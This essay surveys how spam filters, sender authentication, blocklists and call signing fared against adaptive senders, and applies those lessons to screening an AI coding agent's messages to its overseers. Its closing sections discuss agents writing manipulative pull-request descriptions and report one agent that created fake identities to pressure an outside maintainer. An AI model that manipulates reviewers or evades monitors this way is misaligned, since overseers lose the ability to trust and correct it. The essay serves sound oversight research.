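The guessing spammer compares ordinary English, such as news articles, with a collection of spam and picks words that are common in the first and rare in the second. The testing spammer has an account behind the filter and can see which messages arrive. This spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time into a known spam message, stopping as soon as the filter blocks it. That message is only just spam, so adding a single good word gets it through. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it, one at a time,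 and records each one that gets the message through. The spammer only needs to know whether each message arrives, so the attack works without seeing the filter's scores.

Lowd and Meek point out that sending 60,000 test messages is reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes, but not for one who wants to reach 1,000. They also considered making the filter's answers partly random, but a spammer can usually get around that by repeating each test and averaging the results.

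Maximum entropy missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes at the same rate of false positives, but it was easier to beat with test messages. It gave a few words very large weights, and once a spammer had found those words, nine of them were enough to beat the filter. Ranking detectors by their accuracy on ordinary messages can therefore put them in the wrong order when the sender adapts.

### Hiding the text in a picture

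Spammers also tried image spam, which puts the sales pitch in a picture and leaves the email itself with harmless padding text or none at all. Filter makers responded with optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of words into text. Spammers then added speckles, coloured backgrounds and crooked letters, so that people could still read the text but the software often couldn't. They also varied each copy slightly, so that filters couldn't catch it by matching it to a picture they had already blocked.

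Padding exploits a weakness in how a filter weighs evidence. Image spam works because the person sees text that the filter doesn't read, and a better statistical method doesn't fix this. Wittel and Wu list similar tricks, such as splitting words with invisible formatting or encoding the text so that it is readable only after the email program decodes it.

### The game between filter and sender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest as a game in which both sides can gain and lose points. In the main scenario, the spammer gains 20 points for every spam that gets through and loses one for every word added. The filter gains one point for each correct verdict and loses one for each missed spam and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false positive, depending on the version. A spammer who knows the filter's weights looks for the changes that bring a message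 under the threshold while losing the fewest points. If those changes would lose more points than delivery would gain, the spammer sends the message unaltered.

A filter that expects this can plan for it. For any message x′ that arrives, it works out which original spams the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

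An ordinary filter passes a message that has just enough innocent words to score below the spam threshold. The adversary-aware filter treats such a message as suspicious, because disguised spam would look exactly like that.

Dalvi and colleagues tested an adversary-aware filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With a 10-point penalty for each false positive, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spams before anyone tampered with them. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. The adversary-aware filter helped less when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, missing 164 spams compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

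The filter's almost complete recovery from total defeat is impressive, but it assumes that the filter knows the spammer's costs and strategy and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek reasonably considered this unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, with the spammer relearning the filter's behaviour each time, the game never settled. The words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, then returned to them once they looked innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, but it still beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round. In this model, then, continued adaptation preserves most of the value of a filter that could otherwise become useless.

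### Why filtering kept inboxes usable

Statistical filters survived padding mainly because they could be retrained. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, when spam was padded with words chosen with the help of test messages, a naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less of it, and a maximum entropy filter blocked practically none. After retraining on 5,000 further messages, in which the spam was padded and correctly labelled, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the spammers in this experiment had no chance to look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek say they are assuming, and hoping, that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new word lists.

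Large providers can retrain quickly because their users label the data. Graham proposed giving every email program two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and most programs now have something similar. When a campaign reaches thousands of inboxes, reports from the first few recipients can protect everyone else. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) describes a language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Gmail's systems did before. Quick retraining is worthwhile because the threats change fast. Google says in its security whitepaper for business customers that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

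However, spammers can also corrupt a filter that learns from incoming mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless. One way is to send spam full of ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as evidence of spam and blocks legitimate mail until the user switches it off. People also rarely report a message that has fooled them, so user reports are much better at stopping crude advertising than at stopping a well-made deception.

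Graham also proposed slowing spammers down by giving every user a different filter. A spammer can buy or copy a shared filter and adjust a message privately until it passes. If each filter has learned from its user's own mail, the spammer has to send a real message to test each adjustment, and what works on one user may fail on the next.

The economics of spam also helped. By Graham's estimate, at best 15 in a million recipients respond to a spam, and the business survives only because sending is almost free. So a filter doesn't have to stop every spam. It can also work by forcing spammers to tone down what they say. Graham expected future spam to be a bland sentence and a link, which is hard to filter but tempts very few people to click. This argument holds only if the message needs suspicious language to persuade, which is true of an advertisement for pills but much less true of a forged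 note from a colleague.

### How much of the work the text does

Spam filters have used evidence from outside the text almost from the start. Sahami and colleagues gave their classifier single words, about 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 other features. Some of those features described the wording, such as the share of symbols in the subject line. Others described the delivery, such as the sender's type of address, whether the message came through a mailing list, and the time of day.

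Their percentages give rough counts of the errors. With words alone, the filter missed 10 of 175 junk messages and flagged 5 of 76 legitimate ones. Adding phrases saved one legitimate message but caught no more junk. With the other 20 features added, the filter missed 3 junk messages and flagged no legitimate ones. The text was enough to classify most messages correctly, but the other features removed 11 of the 14 remaining errors. The test was tiny and dates from 1998, when senders had barely begun to adapt, so the exact split is weak evidence.

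Graham came to a similar view by comparing his filter with one from 1998 that caught 92% of spam and flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. He thought the most important difference was that the older filter ignored message headers, the lines that record where an email came from and how it travelled. But the older filter had also learned from just 160 spams, so his explanation is an informed guess.

Nobody outside the providers can measure how much of a modern spam filter's success comes from judging content. Google publishes one combined figure for all its defences, and it describes text analysis together with other kinds of evidence. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, an older report, mentions checks on the reputation of links and on their similarity to known ones. It also says that Gmail holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages for closer analysis.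 Gmail's success therefore can't predict how well a designer could screen a model's messages by their text alone. Published results for text-only filters are weaker, and most come from tests on messages whose senders weren't trying to get past that particular filter.

Email filters have also benefited from a high base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful. According to ITPro, 50% to 70% of the messages that Gmail received were spam. At that rate, most flags are correct even if the filter sometimes errs, and there are plenty of examples for retraining.

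### What a 99.9% block rate leaves out

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails every minute. An older post, *5 scams to watch out for this holiday season*, gives the same percentage and says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If exactly 99.9% were blocked, about 15 million would still get through daily. Spread over all of Gmail's users, that is a very good result, and most people see little spam in their inboxes.

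The 99.9% figure has serious gaps as a measure of protection. It leaves out false positives, so a filter that blocked every email would score 100%. It also depends on Google knowing which messages it missed, which is hard when the recipients didn't notice anything wrong. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Google's other numbers. In the 2024 post, Google says that the new language model alone blocks 20% more spam than before, but a filter that already stops 99.9% of a given volume of spam can block only about 0.1% more, so the 20% must refer to a different or larger body of mail. Google also says in the post that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than in the same period a year earlier. This is more informative because it measures what got through, although it too counts only what users recognised.

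The biggest problem is that a block rate counts every message equally. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a fraudulent email to one person, makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from the security company Barracuda. A filter that stopped every generic phishing email and let in every personal one would therefore block 99.9% of phishing emails but miss the kind of attack linked to most data breaches. Someone screening messages to an overseer has more reason to care about those few personal attacks than about the bulk.

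### AI-written phishing

AI has made those personal attacks easy to produce. It has also changed ordinary spam, though perhaps with less effect on filters. A study by Barracuda and university researchers estimated that AI was writing about half of all spam (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*). Attackers used it to fix their grammar and to test versions of a message against each other. Asaf Cidon of Columbia University, who worked on the study, wasn't worried as long as AI-written spam remained text. But the study examined malicious emails that Barracuda had already detected, so it can't show how much AI-written mail gets past the filters.

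Results from laboratory detectors are fairly encouraging. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that models trained only on older phishing often struggle with AI-written phishing, because the differences in wording they learned have faded. But one detector it describes, trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, reached an F1 score of 91% on a test with 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. (An F1 score combines the share of harmful emails caught with the share of flags that are correct.) Another recognised 98.96% of the AI-written phishing in its own test. In both tests, the emails were written before the detector judged them, and nobody rewrote the ones it caught.

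An attacker with a language model can easily do that rewriting. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work by Qi and co-authors in which one model writes a phishing email and a second model criticises it, and the process repeats until the email no longer looks suspicious. This resembles the testing done by Lowd and Meek's spammer of 2005, but the language model changes whole sentences instead of adding stray words, and it can do most of its testing without sending anything to the real filter.

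Czybik and colleagues' own experiment, with about 7,700 staff of a German university, shows how little evidence a filter may have. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, had publicly downloadable language models summarise what it found, and wrote a tailored email, for about three cents each. When they exposed the university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system to their emails, it flagged 1 of 3,949. For the main experiment they had put their server on the filter's list of approved senders to guarantee delivery, so the count is informative only if it comes from a run without that exemption, as their wording implies. The links also led to a harmless training page, so the filter had no malicious website to detect. Even so, the detection rate was far below the laboratory scores.

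The emails also worked on people. Recipients clicked the link in 10.0% of the AI-personalised messages, compared with 3.7% of generic ones written by AI and 4.1% of generic ones written by a person. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails achieved a click rate of 24.2%. All the staff had received a warning about an upcoming phishing exercise, so real attacks might get more clicks.

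These emails were conference invitations and offers of collaboration, of the sort university employees receive every week, so they didn't need the vocabulary of spam. They were fraudulent because the sender and the occasion didn't exist, and no filter can detect that from the wording. Czybik and colleagues think filtering on sender names would have caught their campaign, because they used the same few invented people throughout.

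## What email gained by authenticating senders and blocking sources

The server that receives an email has evidence of where it came from, while the wording alone can't show whether the sender exists. This evidence includes the network address of the machine that delivered the email and the domain (the part of an email address after the @) given as its source. Email providers use it to authenticate senders, which means getting technical proof that a message comes from its stated source, and to refuse mail from sources with a bad record. Neither method depends on what the message says, so rewording it doesn't help the sender.

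### One invoice, three checks

Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, notes that the older email protocols let a sending machine give any domain as its own, so anyone could send mail in a bank's name. Three standards now make this harder. Suppose a timber merchant emails a builder an invoice for £4,000, and the builder sees that it comes from accounts@oakley.example.

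SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that delivers an email. The merchant uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the machines that may send mail for oakley.example. The machine that delivers the invoice gives a return address for undeliverable mail. The builder's email provider looks up the list for the domain in that address and checks whether the machine is on it. But the builder normally doesn't see the return address, so a fraudster can pass SPF by putting their own domain there while the builder still sees accounts@oakley.example.

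DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message. The merchant's server computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it with a secret key, along with lines such as the subject and the visible sender. The signature names a domain, and the builder's provider fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS entry. If anyone has changed the bank details on the way, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. However, the domain in the signature can differ from the one the builder sees, so a fraudster can validly sign a forged invoice with another domain's key.

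DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties both checks to the visible address:

DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain matches) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches)

A match normally allows for subdomains, so a signature from mail.oakley.example would count. If the invoice fails, the provider looks up the merchant's published policy, which is to deliver such mail anyway ("none"), treat it as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse it ("reject"). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* treats the policy only as a preference that receivers can take into account.

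*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) reports that this version of DMARC came out on 20 May 2026 as RFC 9989 and moved DMARC onto the IETF's official standards track. The basic logic is unchanged. Domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as refunds.oakley.example, which a fraudster might invent. They can no longer ask receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing messages. DKIM2, a successor to DKIM, was still a draft when the security company Red Sift described the new standard.

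### What passes, and what fails by accident

The results depend on who sends a message and on how it travels:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoice, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forged invoice from a fraudster's server | Pass, for the fraudster's domain | No signature, or one for the fraudster's domain | Fail |
| Fake invoice from a lookalike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
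| Fake invoice from the merchant's hijacked account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Spam from the spammer's own domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Real invoice, forwarded from the builder's old address | Usually fail | Pass | Pass |
| Real message, passed on by a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| Signed spam that a spammer has copied and sent again | Fail, or pass for another domain | Pass | Pass |

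DMARC stops the direct forgery. But a fraudster who registers oakley-billing.example can publish a valid SPF list, DKIM key and DMARC policy for it. The invoice then passes the checks because it did come from oakley-billing.example, and the builder has to notice that this isn't the merchant's domain. A fraudster who has stolen the merchant's password doesn't need a lookalike domain, because the merchant's own server sends and signs the fake invoice.

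Ordinary spammers don't need to impersonate anyone. They were among the early adopters of SPF, since publishing a list takes almost no effort and a pass might have helped their mail get through any filter that treated every pass as a good sign.

The checks also fail on legitimate mail. When the builder's old email account forwards the invoice to a new one, the forwarding machine isn't on the merchant's list, so SPF usually fails. The DKIM signature survives forwarding only if nobody alters the message. Many mailing lists add a footer or change the subject line, which breaks the signature. If the sender's policy is "reject", some genuine messages never arrive. These are false positives too, even though nobody has judged any content, and they give domain owners a reason to keep the policy at "none". Forwarders can attach a record of the checks a message passed before they changed it, but the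 receiver has to decide whether to trust the forwarder.

Replayed signatures cause the opposite problem. A spammer opens an account with a respected email provider and sends one spam message to their own address, which gives them a copy with the provider's genuine signature. The signature covers the message but not the list of inboxes it is delivered to, so the spammer can send identical copies to a million people, and each copy passes DKIM and DMARC. Providers can limit this by making signatures expire quickly or by counting identical copies, and DKIM2 is meant to tie each signature to its intended recipient.

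### Refusing mail by its source

Blocking sources is cruder than authenticating senders. An IP blocklist is a shared list of network (IP) addresses that have sent spam or shouldn't be sending mail. A receiving server can look up the machines that connect to it and refuse listed ones before they send any message text. Spamhaus, which runs several widely used lists, has one for hijacked machines and another for connections that shouldn't deliver mail directly, mostly home ones.

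Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, gives a rare measurement of how much spam such methods can stop. He studied seven weeks of mail in late 2008 at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In roughly the first five weeks, the provider refused between 32% and 56% of the spam before it reached the content filter, because of a blocklist, a non-existent recipient, an error in the delivery procedure, or greylisting. Greylisting means turning away a delivery at first, on the assumption that a proper mail server will try again and a spammer's software may not. These simpler checks greatly reduced the content filter's work, but still left it about half of the spam. The study covers only one provider, which applied different rules to different customers, and Clayton doesn't report how much legitimate mail the early checks refused.

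Internet providers could also stop spam before it left their networks. Much of it came from botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. An infected home computer can send spam directly to other people's mail servers through port 25, the numbered entry point where mail servers accept mail from one another. Home users rarely need port 25, because their email programs send messages to their provider's server through a different port, with a password. Many internet providers therefore blocked home connections to port 25 on outside servers.

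Port blocking is the closest email comes to channel restriction. An infected computer can't deliver spam directly through a closed port, however clever the wording. It can still use its owner's password to send mail through the provider, but the provider can count those messages, limit them, and suspend the account. The block mainly inconveniences the few customers who want to run a mail server at home. Spammers can also avoid the block by renting servers or hijacking accounts elsewhere.

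### The McColo shutdown

The largest test of source blocking took place on 11 November 2008. Customers of McColo, a Californian hosting company, ran the machines that controlled six major botnets. According to Clayton, complaints about McColo had achieved nothing until the *Washington Post* showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected it to the internet. Both cut it off. The infected computers remained online but no longer received instructions. Martin (2009) reports in *Spam levels recover* that these botnets had been sending more than 75% of the world's spam.

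Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, puts the drop at 70% for the business customers whose mail it handled. Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. The shutdown almost certainly caused this, since the botnets started sending again during the few hours when McColo got a connection through another company, Telia.

However, other reports of the decline ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from people who counted spam only after their blocklists had removed some of it. Clayton's data support this. Blocklist refusals fell by a larger percentage than total spam, and attempts to email non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 on some days to about 50,000. Simple checks were therefore already catching much of the spam that vanished, so many users would have noticed a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

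Spam began to grow again within two weeks and was back at its old level after about four months. If it recovered at a steady rate, the shutdown prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam at the earlier volume. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found some reduction in 87% of the regions that sent spam, yet the total recovered. Martin reports that Google's researchers saw signs that spammers were adapting by building sturdier botnets that sent fewer messages, or by running botnets below capacity to avoid attention.

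Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after the closure of the provider 3FN, and in two days after the closure of Real Host. Security teams then went after the botnets themselves, including one with more than 250,000 infected computers. In the first quarter of 2010, spam was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but still 6% higher than a year earlier. Google's explanation is that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

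The recoveries may have been shorter because spammers had learned to keep spare suppliers, though 3FN and Real Host may also have mattered less to begin with. Either way, blocking a source works only until the sender replaces it. Closing port 25 has a more lasting effect on the connections it covers, because it applies to every home computer on the network, including those not yet infected.

### Rules for bulk senders

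Authentication spread slowly while it was voluntary, because a domain owner who set it up protected other people's inboxes more than their own. The large email providers changed this by requiring it for delivery. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* says that Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022, and that its users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages.

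Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies them to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages, and make it easy to unsubscribe. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer email services in May 2025, and that November Google began delaying or refusing more of the mail that breaks its rules.

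Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the new rules, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to figures from Google's Neil Kumaran relayed by the blog mundo1phone (2024). By its own figure, Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so 265 billion is about 18 days' worth. The number of bulk senders following good security practice rose by 50%. But 36.9% of senders in a survey by the email company Mailgun said they weren't familiar with the rules, although many of them may have been too small for the rules to matter.

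These figures count unauthenticated messages, not harmful ones. The number falls whether a shop or a spammer fixes its settings, even if each keeps sending the same messages as before. A bulk sender can also satisfy the DMARC requirement with a policy of "none", under which receivers may still deliver forgeries of its domain. So the drop is good evidence that large providers can get senders to identify themselves, but it doesn't measure how much fraud they prevented.

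The more important effect is probably on reputation. An email provider can record, for each domain, how many recipients complain, how often its mail goes to dead addresses, and how much of it turns out to be spam. Without authentication, this record is unreliable because a spammer can send mail under the merchant's domain and ruin its reputation. Authentication ties the record to mail that the merchant's own systems sent or signed. The rules use these records to penalise bulk senders whose mail attracts too many complaints.

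### Fraud from authenticated senders

Reputation helps much less against business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager, colleague or supplier by email and persuades someone to make a payment or change the bank details for one. The fake timber invoice is a typical case. The criminal may need to send only one message, too few to build a bad record, and a message from a hijacked account inherits years of good reputation.

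Losses from business email compromise are still very large. IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, ranks it second among all types of internet crime by reported losses in 2025. Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) puts those losses at $3.05 billion, about 15% of the $20.9 billion reported for all internet crime that year. Total losses rose 26% from 2024, according to SecurityWeek.

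These numbers show that a very costly kind of email fraud survived the big fall in unauthenticated mail. Two of its usual methods, lookalike domains and hijacked accounts, pass every authentication check. This doesn't mean authentication failed, because the FBI's totals don't separate messages that passed the checks from those that didn't, and nobody knows how much criminals would have stolen if they could still forge any address.

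Authentication shows who sent a message, or at least whose domain or account did. This makes it possible to hold the sender's past conduct against them, but it doesn't show that the message deserves to be believed. The merchant's hijacked account sends a false invoice with a valid signature, and the merchant could send one too. (For the same reason, an overseer who already knows which model wrote a description would learn little more from a signature on it.)

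### Signed telephone calls

Telephone companies have run a second large test of authentication. Fraudsters and telemarketers use automatic dialling or recorded messages to make robocalls, often with a false number on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets phone companies sign calls to make such forgery harder. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US telecommunications regulator, explains how it works. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record of the caller's number, its own name, and one of three grades:

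- Grade A means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- Grade B means that it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number.
- Grade C means that it can't vouch for either, for example because the call arrived from abroad.

The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious. Unlike a DKIM signature, which the sender's own domain can provide, the grade is a phone company's opinion of its customer, and the company earns money by carrying that customer's calls.

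TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) has the most recent data, from hundreds of phone companies that use its software. Overall, 3.2% of the calls they received were robocalls. Multiplying the share of calls at each grade by the robocall rate at that grade gives an estimate of how many robocalls arrive signed:

| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade | Share of all robocalls (estimate) |
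|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 17% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 7% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 20% |
| Unsigned, or grade not reported | 52.5% | 3.5% (estimate) | 57% |

About 43% of robocalls therefore carried a signature. The true figure may be closer to half, because TransNexus puts the total share of signed calls at 54.8%, about seven points above the sum of its three grades. A signature alone does little to distinguish robocalls from other calls, since roughly 3% of signed calls were robocalls, compared with 3.5% of the rest.

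The grade is more informative. An A roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, while a C multiplies them by about 2.6. Spam filters use likelihood ratios like these. The grade is useful as one piece of evidence among many, but an A alone is far too weak to justify trusting a call.

The evidence the FCC collected looks worse. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the agency that 48% of illegal calls had an A. That is almost three times the estimate from TransNexus' data, but the two figures cover different calls, since many robocalls are legal and some illegal calls aren't robocalls. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B, although the system is meant to expose such calls. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls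 that used a false number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

In all these cases the signature could be technically valid. It proved which phone company had signed the call and that nobody had altered the record since. The grade was false because the company hadn't checked or didn't care, which cryptography can't correct.

Some wrong grades have innocent causes. A company may sell its service through a chain of resellers and never learn who the real caller is, or a customer may use a number that a different company issued. But the worst offenders seem to have learned that an A benefits them. TransNexus reports that the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026. TNS, which analyses calls for phone companies, says that an A is now weaker assurance that a call is legitimate. This closely resembles spammers' early adoption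 of SPF, except that here the senders also grade themselves.

*Robocalls* (2026), a review of research on spam and fraud in international calls, describes one group of researchers who were optimistic in 2020 about STIR/SHAKEN, then the only widespread cryptographic authentication in telephony. The group later published explanations of why STIR/SHAKEN had failed to reduce the volume of robocalls.

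### When a bad record has consequences

Signatures have still helped to show where illegal calls come from. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 companies for 90%. The FCC's register of companies that may pass calls to others listed 10,872 in April 2026. If ZipDX's sample is typical, most illegal calls come through far fewer companies than there are callers, and the FCC could remove most of those calls by dealing with about one in every 400 registered companies, at least until the callers found new ones.

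Phone companies may keep carrying scam calls even after the source has been traced. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls to a company called SK Teleco. The companies that carried its calls were notified each time and kept carrying them. They are paid by volume, so refusing a bad customer costs them money, while the harm falls on the people who answer. Large email providers have better incentives, because the spam they let in annoys their own users.

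Senders can also escape a bad record. In another set of proposals, the FCC (2026) says that its register has to keep ahead of bad actors' ability to enter or re-enter it. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* raises the suspicion that some companies deliberately send signed calls through older parts of the telephone network, which can't carry the signature, so that nobody can trace the calls to them. Spammers do something similar when they abandon a domain that filters flag and register a new one for a few pounds.

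Regulators are therefore trying to make an identity harder to obtain and easier to lose. The FCC has proposed that phone companies verify the ownership and history of any company whose calls they accept, and that they refuse unsigned calls over internet-based connections. It has also suggested a possible deadline of ten business days for the STI-GA, which governs STIR/SHAKEN, to act on evidence of wrongdoing. The STI-GA already removes companies, and its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) describes many removals and additions during 2025 that resulted from FCC orders. The FCC has also adopted rules that require internet phone companies to provide new certifications before they get direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*.

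A simpler remedy is for email providers to trust new identities less. A new domain has no good record to lose, so a provider can accept only a few messages from it at first and allow more as recipients show they want them. This limits how much spam each new domain can deliver before it gets a bad reputation. It does much less to stop a fraudster who needs only one message to reach one bookkeeper.

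## How far the email record applies to an AI model and its overseer

An email provider has to accept mail from strangers, and most of its defences exist for that reason. A company that runs a coding agent usually owns the systems that carry the agent's output to its engineers, so it can block every channel by default and open only the ones it needs. For instance, it might allow pull requests with a short form but block chat messages, emails and comments on other people's changes. The company needs nobody else's agreement to do this, whereas closing port 25 helped only on networks whose owners chose to close it. This difference strongly favours channel restriction.

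Open-source projects, which traditionally let anyone propose a change, show what happens without that control. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as low-value AI output rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects have started to restrict outside contributions in response. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that GitHub now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators they have added. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume but leave a problem of trust. The malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that were already trusted.

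The company's own agent is in a similar position to those accounts, since it is already inside the company. Refusing channels by default can't close the channel that carries the agent's work, and code contains names and comments that an engineer will read. It also doesn't protect people outside the company if the agent can use the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reports that one agent with permitted internet access created fake identities and tried to pressure an outside maintainer into approving its code, but failed.

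### A sender the overseer already knows

The engineer normally knows which agent wrote a description, so authentication is more useful for the evidence the description cites. If the test system signs its own results and the review platform records who approved what, an agent can't invent a passing test or two senior sign-offs. This helps channel restriction because the agent no longer has to report facts that the engineer can get from their source.

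Reputation is easier to build for an AI agent than for an email sender, but harder to use. An agent may write thousands of descriptions under one name, and it can't register a new domain when its record turns bad. But an email provider punishes a bad sender by refusing its mail, and a company that refused an agent's messages would lose the agent's work. The record can also become outdated as soon as the developer replaces the model behind the name.

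### Learning from past messages

Large email providers retrain their filters on vast numbers of reported messages. If a team reviews 50 agent-written descriptions per working day and one in 100 is manipulative, it would need about eight years to collect 1,000 manipulative examples, even if it recognised every one. It would miss some, because people often fail to notice that a model has influenced them. Reviewers may discover some misleading descriptions later, when the code breaks, but a one-sided argument for a defensible choice may never cause a visible failure.

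Unlike email providers, a company has access to the sender. It can instruct a copy of the model to write misleading descriptions, train a classifier on them, and repeat the process whenever the model changes. Developers could also pool examples from many customers. These methods would make content judgment more practical, although manipulation that a model produces on instruction may look different from manipulation that it learns as a way to get changes approved.

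The company can also keep an agent from learning that a classifier flagged its description, whereas a spammer can check with a test account behind the filter. This secrecy is incomplete if the agent sees which changes engineers approve, or if later training rewards approval. The shortage of examples still favours channel restriction, because a rule that allows only certain fields doesn't need to be trained on examples.

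### The cost of a miss

A spam filter can miss some messages without much harm. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, had a botnet include their own test accounts in its mailings. A commercial filter let about one in 760 pharmacy advertisements into the inbox, and Gmail let in about one in 14,600.

The miss rates from the bulk email campaign are a poor guide to how often a classifier would miss manipulation in an agent's descriptions. They come from a single campaign of hundreds of millions of similar messages, whereas an agent's description is specific to one change and one reader. A commercial filter caught almost none of the personalised phishing that Czybik and colleagues sent to university staff. If the bulk rates did apply, an overseer could tolerate them. A filter that missed one in 760 would let through one manipulative description every seven or eight years from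 an agent that wrote 100 a year.

Higher stakes also change how suspicious a classifier should be. It should flag a message when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false positive:

p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the probability that the message is harmful, F is how bad a false positive is, and M is how bad a miss is. Sahami and colleagues used a 99.9% threshold for junk mail, which in effect treats a lost email as 999 times as bad as a piece of junk in the inbox.

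For an overseer, unlike an email user, a missed message usually costs more than a false alarm, because a flag can prompt a second look instead of deleting the message. If a needless second look costs £50 and a wrong approval costs £50,000, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. With one manipulative message in 100, the average message's 1% chance of being manipulative is already ten times the threshold, so the classifier would need good evidence that a message is not manipulative before letting it pass without a second look. The company would then treat nearly all messages the same way, as it would under channel restriction. Content judgment is more useful where engineers can easily undo a bad change, because M is much smaller there.

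### When spam stops paying

Spam also declines when sending it no longer pays. Kanich and colleagues measured its income by running eight of the machines that relayed orders to the infected computers of the Storm botnet. They changed the links in the spam so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, they followed one pharmacy campaign from the mailing list to the checkout:

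| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails to send | 347,590,389 |
| Emails that reached a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the botnet, which implies sales of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or roughly $3.5 million a year at a constant rate. They warn against applying these rates to other campaigns.

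Spam services charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a customer would have paid over $25,000 to send this campaign. The pharmacy business probably kept about half the revenue, so the price of sending would have had to be 20 times lower for the campaign to be worthwhile. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves, and that their profits were thin enough for new defences to hurt them.

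In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months and placed more than 100 orders with the advertised shops. A new domain could cost less than $1 and web hosting as little as $30 a month, but a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to set up. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

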